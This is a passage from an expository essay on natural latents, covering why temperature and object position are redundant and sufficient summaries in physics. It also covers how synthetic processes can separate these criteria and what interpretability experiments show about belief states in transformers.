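| 1 | 82% | 245 K |
| 100 | 8.2% | 24 K |
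| 1 million | 0.082% | 0.24 K |
| 10^20 | 8.2 × 10^−11 | 0.000000024 K |

*Optimal Thermometers with Spin Networks* (2022) notes that measuring the energy is the optimal way to estimate the temperature of a sample at equilibrium, so no other measurement of the atoms would improve on these figures.

Physicists have disagreed about what this error means. According to the review *Temperature in and out of equilibrium* (2017), Charles Kittel objected to talk of temperature fluctuations because temperature is a fixed parameter of the distribution that describes the gas. Benoit Mandelbrot answered by treating the temperature as an unknown that an observer estimates from energy readings, so the formula gives the observer's uncertainty. *Estimate of temperature and its uncertainty in small systems* (2011) also distinguishes the temperature from an observer's estimate of it. The temperature is then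 the latent, and the energy of each chunk is a noisy record of it.

We can also express the error in bits. Suppose an observer initially knows only that the temperature is between 280 and 320 K. Two chunks of 10^20 atoms then share about 28 bits of information, while a full description of either chunk takes about 2 × 10^21 bits. The exact temperature accounts for all 28 shared bits. Its stochastic redundancy error is half a bit per chunk, the same as for the bias of Carol's coin.

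Rounding the temperature to the nearest thousandth of a degree makes it a deterministic redund to within 0.0001 bits. The chunks would still share about 13 bits beyond the rounded value, all about later decimal places. Temperature is therefore a near-exact natural latent if we measure errors in degrees, but less so if we count every bit equally.

### Why distant chunks share nothing else

Wentworth and Lorell, who use the gas as one of their main examples, argue informally that chaos makes distant chunks independent given the temperature. A theorem supports this claim for the velocities in an ideal gas. If the total energy is fixed, the squares of all the velocity components add up to a constant, so the components are the coordinates of a point on a sphere in a space with 3 dimensions per atom. At equilibrium, every point on the sphere is equally likely.

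As *Entropy and a generalisation of `Poincare's Observation'* reports, Persi Diaconis and David Freedman proved that if a distribution stays the same under every rotation of such a space, the first k of its n coordinates are within 2k/n of a mixture of independent normal variables. To sample from such a mixture, one first picks a spread at random and then draws every coordinate independently with that spread. In a gas, temperature sets the spread, so a small part of the gas behaves as if the temperature were a hidden variable and all the velocities were independent given it.

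If two chunks each contain a millionth of the atoms, then k/n is two millionths, and assuming the chunks are independent changes the probability of any event by at most about four in a million. The slight dependence comes from the fixed total energy, since extra energy in one chunk leaves less for the other. *Equivalence of Canonical and Microcanonical Ensembles for Euclidean Lattices* (2026) proves a similar limit for systems whose parts can have only discrete energies.

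Chaos explains why the gas reaches equilibrium. In ordinary air, a molecule travels nearly two hundred times its diameter between collisions, so a small error in its direction becomes a larger error in where it strikes the next molecule. Each collision magnifies the error a few hundredfold. An observer who knew a molecule's direction to ten decimal places could no longer predict it after four or five collisions, which take less than a nanosecond.

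The post *maybe insensitive functions are a natural ontology generator* concludes that a superintelligence and a human scientist would describe such a gas in the same way, by tracking its energy and treating the rest as random. This is because every large-scale prediction except those about conserved quantities comes to depend on ever later decimal places of the gas's initial state, which no observer could measure.

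Collisions spread information over correlations among so many molecules that no one could recover it from a few chunks. The information is not destroyed, because the laws of motion are reversible. A perfectly ideal gas, whose atoms never collide, would keep its initial mixture of speeds for as long as its walls did not disturb it.

### Slow and fast variables

The same account applies to two moments in time instead of two places. Wentworth and Lorell describe it for a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its current one. Suppose one component of the state almost certainly stays the same over some number of steps, while the rest becomes thoroughly mixed. The first and last states then have the same slow component and are nearly independent given it, so the slow component is an approximate natural latent.

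For example, suppose a fly is in one of two identical rooms. Each second, it has a 50% chance of moving to a random spot in the same room and a one-in-a-million chance of changing rooms. The chance that it stays in its original spot for T seconds is about 2^−T, or about 10^−30 for 100 seconds. The chance that it changes rooms in those 100 seconds is about 0.01%. Someone who knows where the fly started therefore has only about 0.0015 bits of uncertainty about which room it is in now, but has no idea where in the room it is.

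The latent exists only over a certain range of time gaps. After one second, the fly's exact spot still matters, so the room is not yet a good mediator. After 10 million seconds, or about four months, the starting room gives no information about the current one. Temperature in a ten-centimetre box of still air also works as a latent only over a certain range. The directions of the molecules become unpredictable within a nanosecond, and conduction evens out temperature differences in about a minute. If the box loses heat to its surroundings over many hours, its temperature is a good latent for moments more than a few minutes but much less than several hours apart.

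Wentworth describes a more general result, the telephone theorem, in the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. It is named after the game in which players whisper a message down a line. Each player hears only the previous one, so the amount of information about the original message can fall along the line but never rise. It also cannot fall below zero, so the loss at each step must eventually approach zero. Any information that reaches players arbitrarily far down the line must therefore pass between them almost perfectly. In physics, the best candidates for such information are conserved quantities like energy.

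### Why six numbers describe a solid object

A water bottle contains about a mole of particles, or 6 × 10^23, and each has three coordinates. Yet Wentworth points out in the interview that six numbers (three for position and three for orientation) are enough to say where the bottle is, and a few more describe its lid.

These six numbers correspond to sliding and turning the whole bottle, which leave the distances between its atoms unchanged. Any other movement pushes some atoms together or pulls others apart, and the bonds between them resist. So the bonds play the same role as the exchange of energy in a gas. If someone knocks the bottle, the vibrations soon become heat, which removes other patterns that distant parts might have shared.

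If an observer knows the bottle's shape, three points that are not in a line determine its position and orientation. A single distinctively shaped patch may be enough, but the smooth patches of a round plate look the same, so a few patches are safer.

The motion of the atoms limits this redundancy. An atom in a solid at room temperature vibrates by roughly 10^−11 metres, or a twentieth of its width. Neighbouring atoms move together, and long sound waves shift the whole patch at once, so averaging over the atoms locates the patch less precisely than it would if they vibrated independently. By a standard estimate for an elastic solid, the error is √(kT/(Ea)), where E is the stiffness of the material and a is the width of the patch. For a cubic millimetre of glass or metal, which contains about 10^20 atoms, that is about 10^−14 metres, compared with 10^−21 metres for independent vibrations.

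This error is ten million times what independent atoms would give, but still tiny. Using the patch to predict the position of the far side of a ten-centimetre object multiplies the error by about a hundred, to 10^−12 metres, much less than the width of an atom. Bonds between atoms therefore make position redundant, but they also limit how much an observer gains by averaging over more atoms.

### Copies of position in light

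People usually locate an object from the light it scatters. Riedel and Zurek (2011), in *Redundant Information from Thermal Illumination*, give the example of a chair. Eyes interact only with photons that have already left the chair, so looking does not move it, and several people can look at once and agree on where it is.

Wojciech Zurek made this copying central to his theory of quantum Darwinism. Quantum mechanics allows an object to be in a superposition of two places. Contact with the surroundings quickly turns this into what looks like ordinary uncertainty about which place the object is in, a process called decoherence. Quantum Darwinism adds that the surroundings record the object's state, and that only some kinds of information are copied many times. The review *Quantum Theory of the Classical* (2022) stresses that an eye usually intercepts only a tiny fraction of the photons, which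 is why observers can agree about the information that is copied many times.

Riedel and Zurek (2010), in *Quantum Darwinism in an Everyday Environment*, estimated the number of copies by modelling a small sphere in a superposition of two places, lit from one direction by a hot object. One bit describes which place the sphere is in, and they calculated how much of this bit an observer could recover from a given fraction of the photons. At first, every additional photon adds new information. Later, a small fraction of the photons gives almost the whole bit, and further photons only repeat it.

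They define the redundancy R as the number of separate groups of photons that each give all but a fraction δ of the bit. Once light has been falling on the sphere for much longer than the decoherence time τ, this number is approximately

R ≈ (t/τ) / ln(1/(2δ ln 2))

where t is the time since the light came on. The number of copies grows in proportion to t and depends only weakly on the accuracy required. For δ = 10%, a new copy appears about every 2 decoherence times, and for δ = 1%, about every 4.3. A single photon may carry almost no information about the position, since the formula depends on the group as a whole.

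One microsecond of sunlight probably imprints the location of a dust grain one micrometre across at most a few thousand times, because only a few thousand photons strike the grain in that time and each separate copy needs at least one scattered photon. Riedel and Zurek conclude that the number is about 100 million, which is probably far too high. Their formula also assumes an object much smaller than the wavelength of the light, but the grain is about twice as wide as a typical wavelength of sunlight. Even a few thousand copies per microsecond would add up to hundreds of millions in a tenth of a second.

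Everyday objects produce many more. A cup in a normally lit room scatters nearly 10^16 visible photons per second, and a few billion of them enter an eye two metres away. About two million pupils would fit around the cup at that distance, and each would receive different photons.

### What is contested about quantum Darwinism

Spectrum broadcast structure, one formal definition of redundancy in this field, requires the parts of the environment to be independent given the object's state, and each part to distinguish the possible states perfectly. These two conditions are the quantum counterparts of mediation and redundancy, so an exact spectrum broadcast structure is much like an exact natural latent.

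In *Redundant Records of the Past*, Strasberg (2026) argues that the models behind quantum Darwinism are too special to explain redundancy in general. They need carefully chosen interactions between the object and its surroundings, and usually surroundings whose parts start out uncorrelated. They also conflict with thermalisation, in which large systems settle into equilibrium and mix up their local records. Strasberg concludes that quantum Darwinism and thermalisation cannot both be typical.

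His other objection is that a high count of copies doesn't guarantee that people can read any of them. In the calculations for scattered light, the information is in the phase of the photons, meaning the timing of their waves. For an object smaller than a virus in a superposition of two very close places, the differences in phase are far too small for an eye to detect.

Strasberg accepts that scattered photons contain redundant information about objects but disputes how it gets there. An object much larger than the wavelength of light leaves easily visible records through ordinary optics, including its colour and brightness, even if it was never in a superposition. Past events can leave many records too. Dinosaur bones are one of his examples, although by one estimate people have recovered fossils from only between one in 16,000 and one in 80 million *Tyrannosaurus rex*. Ordinary optics is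 enough to explain why a cup's position is redundant, however physicists settle this dispute.

### Removing the ingredients

If this account is right, taking away any of these processes should change the latent. One example is a gas far from equilibrium. Someone fills the two halves of a ten-centimetre box with gas at temperatures chosen independently between 280 and 320 K, then removes the wall between them. At first, the temperature of one half can't be used to predict the other, so only a constant is redundant across the two. If conduction alone evens out the gas, the difference shrinks by a factor of e about every minute, and the two temperatures agree to more and more decimal places. A difference of 40 K takes about twenty minutes to shrink to 0.000000024 K, the limit of what can be resolved from a chunk of 10^20 atoms.

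When an ice cube melts, its molecules can move away from their neighbours. In still water, a molecule drifts about seven millimetres in an hour, and stirring spreads neighbouring molecules through the whole glass in seconds. After that, you can't infer anything from one molecule's position about where the others are, except that they are in the same glass. The water also has no equivalent of the ice cube's orientation. But its parts still exchange energy, so its temperature remains redundant. If the water froze again, its parts would share a new orientation.

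Light can also fail to carry an object's position to more than one place. Riedel and Zurek note that a single energetic particle can cause decoherence without leaving multiple copies of the object's position, and that collisions among air molecules scramble the records those molecules carry. In their model, light that arrives equally from every direction, as in an oven at a uniform temperature, produces no copies, because the photons' directions are already completely random and scattering cannot make them more random. Any part of such an oven can still be used to measure its temperature, even though no small group of observers could learn an object's position from the light inside.

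Now suppose a cup is sealed in a box with a lamp and a single camera, and the two observables are the camera's image and the reading of a thermometer outside the box. The cup's position affects the image but not the thermometer, so it is neither redundant nor part of the smallest mediator. As with the noisy notebooks, it loses redundancy and minimal sufficiency together but stays simple, since six numbers still describe it.

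### How many weak signals become a strong one

A gas and a beam of scattered light are physically very different, but in both, many parts each carry a weak signal of the same latent. The noisier notebooks from the coin example show how quickly such signals add up. When each notebook is wrong 30% of the time, a reader of one still has 0.88 bits of uncertainty about the coin. If two readers each get a separate set of 101 such notebooks and go by the majority, each reader is wrong about once in 75,000 tosses and has less than 0.0003 bits of uncertainty on average. The coin and each notebook's error rate are unchanged, but with each set treated as one observable, the coin is very nearly an exact natural latent.

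This works only if the errors are mostly independent. Suppose each of N readings has an error with standard deviation σ, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ. The standard deviation of their average is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

With ρ = 0, this error falls to zero as N grows. With ρ = 0.01, it never falls below a tenth of σ, however many readings there are. The parts must therefore be coupled strongly enough to share the latent but weakly enough for their errors to differ. In most gases, errors are correlated only over short distances, although near a critical point they can be correlated across the whole system.

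Strasberg gives an extreme example of correlated errors, in which every part of the environment matches the object's state almost perfectly, but when one part is wrong, they all are. This is like photocopying one notebook a thousand times. Someone who reads the thousandth copy knows no more about the coin than someone who reads the first. The copies' exact natural latent is the entry in the original notebook, including any error, rather than the coin.

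Human senses and cameras nearly always combine signals from enormous numbers of atoms or photons. If each signal carries even a little information about a latent, and the errors are mostly independent, the latent will look almost perfectly redundant once the signals are combined.

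## How can redundancy be separated from sufficiency in a synthetic process?

Natural data combine so many weak signals that a latent which mediates between large chunks is nearly always redundant too. The designer of a synthetic process can choose how many signals there are and what they share besides the latent. The designer also knows the value of the latent planted in the process, and can calculate its mediation and redundancy errors exactly.

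Wentworth and Lorell suggest that the two criteria match different pressures on a learner. A system that predicts some observables from others, but can pass only a little information between them, should tend to keep the smallest mediator. A system whose reasoning must not depend on any individual input should tend to track the largest redund. If a natural latent exists, both pressures lead a learner to it.

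### Noisier copies of a hidden bit

A small extension of the notebook example gives a mediator with almost any degree of redundancy. The designer takes three steps:

1. Toss a fair coin and call the result L.
2. Write m copies of L into each observable.
3. Flip each copy independently with probability p.

The flips are independent, so L is an exact mediator whatever m and p are. How much one observable reveals about L depends on both settings. If k of the m copies are wrong, the odds in favour of the true value are ((1 − p)/p)^(m−2k) to 1. Averaging over k gives

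H(L|Xi) = Σ (m choose k) p^k (1 − p)^(m−k) log₂(1 + (p/(1 − p))^(m−2k))

The table shows the uncertainty about L, in bits, that remains after reading one observable.

| Error rate of each copy | 1 copy | 5 copies | 25 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.043 | under 0.000001 |
| 30% | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.070 |
| 45% | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.84 |

With p fixed at 30%, a designer can take L from almost no useful redundancy to almost perfect redundancy by changing only m. Different settings can also produce the same redundancy. For example, 25 copies that are each wrong 30% of the time leave 0.07 bits of uncertainty about L, and so does a single copy that is wrong 0.84% of the time. The designer can therefore hold redundancy constant while changing how much counting a learner has to do.

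As in the notebook example, noise removes redundancy and minimality together. It also makes L less useful to learn. If two observables each contain one copy with a 45% error rate, they share only 0.00007 bits, and a network that ignored L would predict almost as well. The designer can fix this by adding observables. In a row of 101 entries, each wrong 30% of the time, a learner who knows L has 0.88 bits of uncertainty about each entry instead of 1 bit. The entries have about 11 bits of dependence in total, all because of L, even though each entry alone provides little information about L.

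A learner that reads these entries in order needs to remember only the log-odds of L, which is the logarithm of the odds that L is 1. Each 1 adds ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, and each 0 subtracts the same amount. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) derives that a running total of this kind is the only information needed for prediction when the data have a hidden common cause. Transformers are the type of neural network behind most language models. If the title is accurate and small transformers track this total, they can use a latent that individual observations reveal poorly. But L becomes nearly natural again if the learner treats each half of the row as one observable, so an experiment on strong redundancy has to limit how many entries a learner can combine.

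### A shared bit among correlated neighbours

The opposite case is a latent that every observable reveals perfectly but that leaves some of the dependence between them unexplained. Imagine a row of tiles, all the same colour, whose touching edges tend to match. The designer builds it as follows:

1. Toss a fair coin, L, and copy it without error into every tile as the tile's colour.
2. Give each tile a right edge, which is a new random bit.
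3. Set each tile's left edge to the right edge of the tile before it, flipped with probability q. The first tile's left edge is random.

Every tile shows the colour, so H(L|Xi) = 0 for every i. Given the colour, two neighbouring tiles still share 1 − h(q) bits through their edges, where h(q) is the entropy of a bit that is 1 with probability q. This is the mediation error at each join. It is 0 bits when q is 50%, the only value at which L is an exact natural latent, and rises to 0.12 bits at 30%, 0.50 bits at 11% and 1 bit at 0%.

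These errors add up along the row. With q at 11%, the edges at the nine joins between ten tiles account for 4.5 bits of dependence that the colour cannot explain, although the colour has only 1 bit of entropy. A mediator must therefore include information about the edges too. A learner that favours redundancy should keep only the colour, while one that favours sufficiency should also keep the edges, at least while it is predicting a neighbouring tile.

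The row must have at least three tiles. If it had only two, with perfectly matching edges, both tiles would reveal the shared edge, so the edge would be redundant as well as sufficient. In a longer row, distant tiles don't reveal that edge.

If the designer shows the learner only every second tile, the colour becomes an exact natural latent again, because only neighbouring tiles have matching edges. Temperature likewise mediates only between chunks of gas that are not too close together.

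### Information that no single observable contains

Both of these processes put some information about L into each observable. Encryption can remove even that. Let R and S be independent fair bits, and let "R xor S" be 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ. The designer sets

X1 = R, X2 = R xor S, Y = S

X1 is a random key, X2 is a message encrypted with the key, and Y is the original message. Neither the key nor the encrypted text alone provides any information about the message, so H(S|X1) = H(S|X2) = 1 bit. Together they determine the message exactly, so H(S|X1,X2) = 0.

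X1 and X2 are independent, so I(X1;X2) = 0. Given S, either one determines the other, so I(X1;X2|S) = 1 bit. S is therefore a worse mediator between X1 and X2 than a constant, which would leave them independent.

The result depends on how we group the variables into observables. If X1 and X2 together form one observable and Y is the other, S is an exact natural latent, because each observable determines S and the two are independent given S. If all three variables are separate observables, the largest redund is a constant, but any exact mediator must determine all the data. This is because each variable is a function of the other two, and a mediator must make it independent of them. Both conditions can hold only if the mediator determines each variable.

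Weak redundancy requires only that a latent can still be recovered after any one observable is dropped. Any two of the three observables determine the third, so the pair (R, S), which is a complete description of the data, is weakly redundant, even though strong redundancy picks out nothing here.

Secret sharing extends this to more observables. Adi Shamir's 1979 scheme divides a secret into n shares so that any k of them reveal it and any k − 1 reveal nothing. For k = 2, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis. The designer picks a random slope and hands out other points on the line. Two points fix the line, but one point is compatible with every possible secret. To make this exact, we can do the arithmetic with the whole numbers from 0 to 6, going back to 0 after 6. A secret of 3 and a slope of 2 then give the five shares 5, 0, 2, 4 and 6.

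The designer can adjust k, replacing the line with a random polynomial of degree k − 1 for larger k. The next table gives the results for five shares, in units of the secret's entropy (log₂ 7, or about 2.81 bits). "Dependence" is the sum of the shares' separate entropies minus their joint entropy.

| Shares needed (k) | Uncertainty about S from one share | Uncertainty about S from four shares | Dependence among shares | Dependence once S is known |
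|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With k = 1, every share is a copy of the secret, so the secret is a natural latent. With k = 2, the secret is neither a redund nor a mediator, although four shares still determine it. For every k above 1, learning the secret makes the shares more dependent by exactly one unit, because each share is still completely unpredictable on its own but the polynomial has one fewer unknown coefficient. The secret helps to generate every share, but it fails as a mediator because the other coefficients also affect every share. A designer therefore has to calculate the mediation error of a planted latent rather than assume it is zero.

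*Semantic Interaction Information Mediates Compositional Generalization in Latent Space* (Schwarcz, 2026) tests whether networks can learn to use information spread out like this. In its task, which is modelled on xor, several hidden variables jointly determine the chance of each observation, and the network must report the value of one hidden variable. An observer who updates beliefs about each variable separately does worse than one who considers all combinations of their values, and the gap grows with the number of variables.

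With two hidden variables, a fully trained recurrent network (one that reads its input step by step and carries a memory forward) matched the better observer. An echo-state network, whose internal connections stay random while only its output layer learns, matched the worse one and was sometimes confidently wrong. The echo-state network performed optimally with one hidden variable, so poor memory doesn't explain the failure. The experiment shows that some networks can use information that appears only in combination. It is weaker evidence that they would discover such latents unaided, because the networks received the rules of interaction as input and trained on the ideal observer's beliefs.

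### States that the future does not reveal

Time-series data divide naturally into two observables, the past and the future. The causal state is the minimal sufficient statistic of the past for the future, so all pasts that lead to the same predictions share one state. *Time's Barbed Arrow* (Crutchfield, Ellison and Mahoney, 2009) explains that the past and future are independent given this state, and that it has the least entropy of all states that predict equally well.

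The statistical complexity of a process is the entropy of its causal state, or how much information an ideal predictor has to store. The excess entropy is the mutual information between past and future. Subtracting the excess entropy from the statistical complexity gives the crypticity, which *How Hidden are Hidden Processes?* (2011) describes as the amount of stored information that is hidden from observations. The crypticity equals H(state|future), so it is the state's redundancy error. The past always determines the state, so the state is an exact natural latent when its crypticity is zero.

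The golden mean process is a simple example with non-zero crypticity. It produces strings of 0s and 1s in which no two 0s are adjacent:

1. After a 1, write 0 with probability f and 1 otherwise.
2. After a 0, always write 1.

The causal state is the last symbol. With f at one half, two thirds of the symbols are 1s, so the state's entropy is h(1/3), or 0.918 bits. If the next symbol is 0, the last one must have been 1. If the next symbol is 1, which happens two thirds of the time, the last one is equally likely to have been 0 or 1. The future therefore leaves 2/3 × 1 = 0.667 bits of uncertainty about the state, and past and future share only the remaining 0.252 bits. *Information Accessibility and Cryptic Processes* (Mahoney, Ellison and Crutchfield, 2009) gives the same three values as log₂ 3 − 2/3, 2/3 and log₂ 3 − 4/3.

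In general, the state's entropy is h(1/(1 + f)) and its crypticity is h(f)/(1 + f). Raising f from one half to 1 barely changes how much a predictor must remember, but it makes the state fully redundant.

| Chance of a 0 after a 1 | State entropy (bits) | Shared by past and future (bits) | Crypticity (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.918 | 0.252 | 0.667 |
| 70% | 0.977 | 0.459 | 0.518 |
| 90% | 0.998 | 0.751 | 0.247 |
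| 100% | 1 | 1 | 0 |

When f is 100%, the process alternates between 0 and 1 forever, and either half of the string reveals the pattern. When f is lower, only a constant is redundant across past and future, for the same reason as in the notebook example. Raising f also makes the string more predictable, which could itself affect what a network learns.

A second process, the even process, avoids that problem. It produces 1s only in blocks of even length. After a 0 or a completed pair of 1s, it produces a 0 with probability one half and otherwise starts a new pair. One third of its symbols are 0s, each new symbol adds an average of 0.667 bits, and the state has an entropy of 0.918 bits, all as in the golden mean process with f at one half. But its crypticity is zero, because the state is whether the current block has so far had an even or odd number of 1s, and an observer can work this out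 by counting the 1s back to the last 0 or forward to the next 0.

The golden mean and even processes are an almost ideal matched pair, since they differ in redundancy but have the same symbol frequencies, randomness and state entropy. However, the golden mean state is easier to compute, because a predictor needs only the last symbol, while in the even process it may have to look back any number of steps. If a network represented the golden mean state more clearly, that would therefore be only weak evidence against redundancy.

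Mahoney and colleagues describe another adjustable family, in which at least k 1s must follow every 0. The golden mean process is the case k = 1. The family's crypticity is 2k/(k + 2), which rises towards 2 bits as k grows. But the state's entropy grows faster, so the hidden fraction falls from 73% for k = 1 to 55% for k = 6. Varying the probability f is therefore the better way to separate the criteria.

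The amount a predictor must remember can also depend on the direction of time. In one process that Crutchfield and colleagues analyze, predicting the future takes 1.52 bits and reconstructing the past takes 1.85 bits, although past and future share only 1.25 bits. The amount is the same in both directions for the golden mean process, which *Prediction, Retrodiction, and The Amount of Information Stored in the Present* (2009) uses to show that a process can be symmetric in time and still have crypticity.

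Hidden information may also matter for different lengths of time. *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025) divides crypticity into a transient part and a part that keeps influencing later states. In the golden mean process, all the crypticity is transient. Whenever the future symbols don't determine the current state, the next symbol is a 1, which takes the process to the same state whichever state it was in.

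### What small transformers represent

An ideal predictor has to remember the causal state, and several experiments have tested whether real networks represent it. These experiments use hidden Markov models, in which a hidden state changes at random and emits a symbol at each step. An observer who knows the rules but sees only the symbols can assign a probability to each hidden state. This list of probabilities is called the belief state.

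Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers to predict the next symbol and looked for the belief state in the networks' residual stream, the list of numbers that passes from layer to layer. The networks had four layers, a residual stream of 64 numbers and a context window of ten symbols. One of the processes used to generate the training data, Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols. Its belief states form a fractal when drawn as points in a triangle.

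A linear map from the final layer to the triangle reproduced the pattern, which emerged gradually during training. The pattern also appeared when the researchers fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest, but it collapsed to the centre of the triangle when they shuffled which belief belonged to which input.

Mess3 separates sufficiency from redundancy well. Every symbol can follow any context, so only a constant is an exact redund between past and future. The past and future share at most log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, because the process has only three hidden states. The exact belief state contains much more information, since different contexts generally lead to slightly different beliefs. The networks represented these small differences, as sufficiency predicts.

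But in Mess3, the belief state and the probabilities of the next symbol determine each other. A network trained to output those probabilities must represent them somewhere, so the experiment cannot show that it represents the hidden state rather than just the probabilities.

For this reason, Shai and colleagues also used a process that generates two random bits, then their XOR, and repeats. In this process, many different belief states give the same prediction for the next symbol. The researchers compared distances inside the network with distances between belief states and found an R² (the fraction of variation that a fit explains) of 0.95. For distances between next-symbol predictions, R² was only 0.31. The network therefore kept information that was useful only for later predictions, but the belief states appeared only when the researchers combined the activity of all the layers.

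Unlike Mess3, this second process doesn't separate the criteria. Once an observer knows where each group of three begins, the causal state has log₂ 3 + 2/3, or about 2.25, bits of entropy. An observer who sees only a long stretch of the future can recover the state by finding where the groups begin and solving for the missing bit. So the state is an exact natural latent between a long past and a long future. But it is redundant only between long stretches, because any two individual symbols are independent.

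Training on prediction would also probably produce these results whichever latents learners naturally prefer, because it rewards sufficiency directly and does not reward redundancy at all. To predict as well as possible at every step, a recurrent network must keep all the past information that bears on the future. Shai and colleagues hypothesize that this argument extends to transformers. A fairer test would hide some of the inputs at random, so that a learner would also benefit from relying on latents it could recover from any of the inputs.

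The linear form of the representation is less predictable. Rick Goldstein built a transformer by hand that predicts the xor process perfectly without representing the belief states linearly, and training could in principle have found a similar solution. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports the linear pattern in both recurrent networks and transformers, which is some evidence that different designs converge on it.

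### Sufficient or minimal?

Finding the belief state inside a network doesn't show that the network discarded everything else. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines a belief state as any function of the history that predicts the future as well as the whole history does, so the entire history counts as a belief state. The designer's hidden states may also be more detailed than necessary. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) notes that beliefs about hidden states match the causal states only if the model has no superfluous states. For example, if a designer split one hidden state into two with identical behaviour, no network could learn from the data which of the two was active.

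Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested economy more directly. They ran five three-state processes and combined their outputs at each step into one of 432 symbols, so the transformer's input did not directly show that there were five processes. A joint belief over all combinations of hidden states varies in 3^5 − 1 = 242 dimensions. But because the processes are independent, a separate belief about each one is just as good for prediction and needs only 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions.

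After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's activity. A network with a residual stream of 480 numbers, large enough for all 242 dimensions, gave a similar result. These results favour a compact sufficient latent over a merely sufficient one, but they don't test redundancy.

In the more revealing experiment, the researchers made the compact latent insufficient by replacing the symbol with a random one with probability ε. Nothing marks which symbols are genuine, so a learner's beliefs about the five processes become correlated, and keeping them separate loses predictive information. The networks still compressed to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed there when ε was small but later expanded to recover the lost information when ε was larger.

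Early in training, then, the networks used a simpler latent even though it made their predictions worse. They learned a sufficient latent only if the loss in accuracy was large enough and training went on for long enough. A test of only fully trained networks could miss the early stage. In these processes, however, the belief about each component and the probabilities of its next output determine each other, as in Mess3, so the experiment provides little evidence about information that is useful only later.

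### Large language models and less visible states

All of these networks were trained on the process they were tested on. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead gave six existing language models strings of 20,000 letters, made up of F, Q and V. The strings came from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of which the researchers designed for the study. The language models' predictions usually stopped improving after 5,000 to 10,000 letters.

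From that point on, a linear map could recover the belief state from the models' activity with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99. In two of the four families of processes, it was more accurate than is possible from the true next-letter probabilities alone. The belief states also affected the output. When the researchers replaced the belief in the activity for the last ten letters, the models' predictions moved towards those that the new belief implied. Inserting a random belief instead did not move them towards those predictions.

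Some of the high R² arises because a linear map from thousands of numbers is easy to fit. Activity from strings with little or no hidden structure also gave surprisingly good fits to beliefs based on the last few letters, although usually not as good as activity from the real process. The models' predictions were also far from ideal, with the largest model typically about as accurate as a rule that uses only the last three to five letters. Balcells and colleagues leave open whether the information beyond the next letter affects later predictions. The results extend the case for predictive sufficiency to large models, but the comparisons were with next-letter probabilities and short-memory rules, not redundant latents.

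*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) comes closer to varying redundancy, because it changes how much the symbols reveal about the hidden state. It groups a transformer's activity into discrete states and compares them with the true hidden states. When the symbols revealed the state moderately well, trained networks tracked the changes between states clearly better than untrained ones. When the state was hard to infer from the symbols, this advantage disappeared, and interventions on the recovered states no longer had distinct effects.

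A preference for redundant latents would produce this result, since the hidden state is still a mediator but individual symbols carry little information about it. But noisier symbols also make the state less useful for prediction, which weakens the training pressure to learn it. The xor construction could separate these explanations by replacing each clear binary symbol with two symbols, a random key followed by the xor of that key and the original symbol. Neither would reveal anything about the hidden state on its own, but together they would be exactly as informative as the original.

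## Why are real-world latents simple, and how can simplicity be varied alone?

The golden mean and even processes were almost perfectly matched, but one process's state was easier to compute than the other's. Mismatches like this are common because redundant latents in nature are usually simple too. To test whether simplicity matters by itself, a designer must choose which kind of simplicity to vary, then vary it while holding redundancy and sufficiency fixed.

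### Three meanings of "simple"

A latent can be simple because it has a short description, takes little computation to find, or has few dimensions. Temperature is simple in all three ways, but some other latents are not.

| Latent | Few dimensions | Short description | Cheap to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature of a gas | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Text of a novel, given one printed copy | No | No | Yes |
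| One-bit labels that someone gave to a million pictures by tossing coins | Yes | No | Yes, with the list of labels |
| Whether a 600-digit number has an even number of prime factors | Yes | Yes | No known fast method |

Even a very small system can have a short description and still take a lot of computation to predict. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Eight bits specify any of the 256 possible rules, so all the rules have equally short descriptions, and all are equally local. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, trained language models to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps, given its random starting state. The models quickly learned to predict rule 15, improved slowly but steadily on rule 54, and made no progress on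 rule 30.

### Why physical latents have all three

Momentum and the number of particles are sums over the parts of a system, and so is energy, at least when the parts interact only over short distances. A sum is a single number however many parts there are, its definition is short, and computing it takes one addition per part. A learner can also estimate it from a sample of the parts, which is why the learner can infer the temperature of the rest of a gas from the energy of one chunk.

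Statisticians reached a related result from the other direction. Suppose someone draws n independent readings from a distribution with an unknown parameter θ. A sufficient statistic, which preserves everything they reveal about θ, generally has to grow with n. In the 1930s Bernard Koopman, Edwin Pitman and Georges Darmois independently worked out when it can stay the same size. Under certain conditions, the distribution must belong to an exponential family, which means that its density has the form

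p(x|θ) = h(x) exp(η(θ) · t(x) − A(θ))

Here t(x) is a fixed list of quantities computed from one reading, η(θ) gives their weights, h(x) does not depend on θ, and A(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Multiplying the densities of n readings adds their exponents, so the readings affect the estimate of θ only through the sum t(x1) + … + t(xn).

At equilibrium, the probability that an atom is in a state with energy E is proportional to exp(−E/kT). This is an exponential family in which t is the energy and the weight is −1/kT. The total energy is therefore a sufficient statistic for the temperature, whether the sample contains ten atoms or 10^20.

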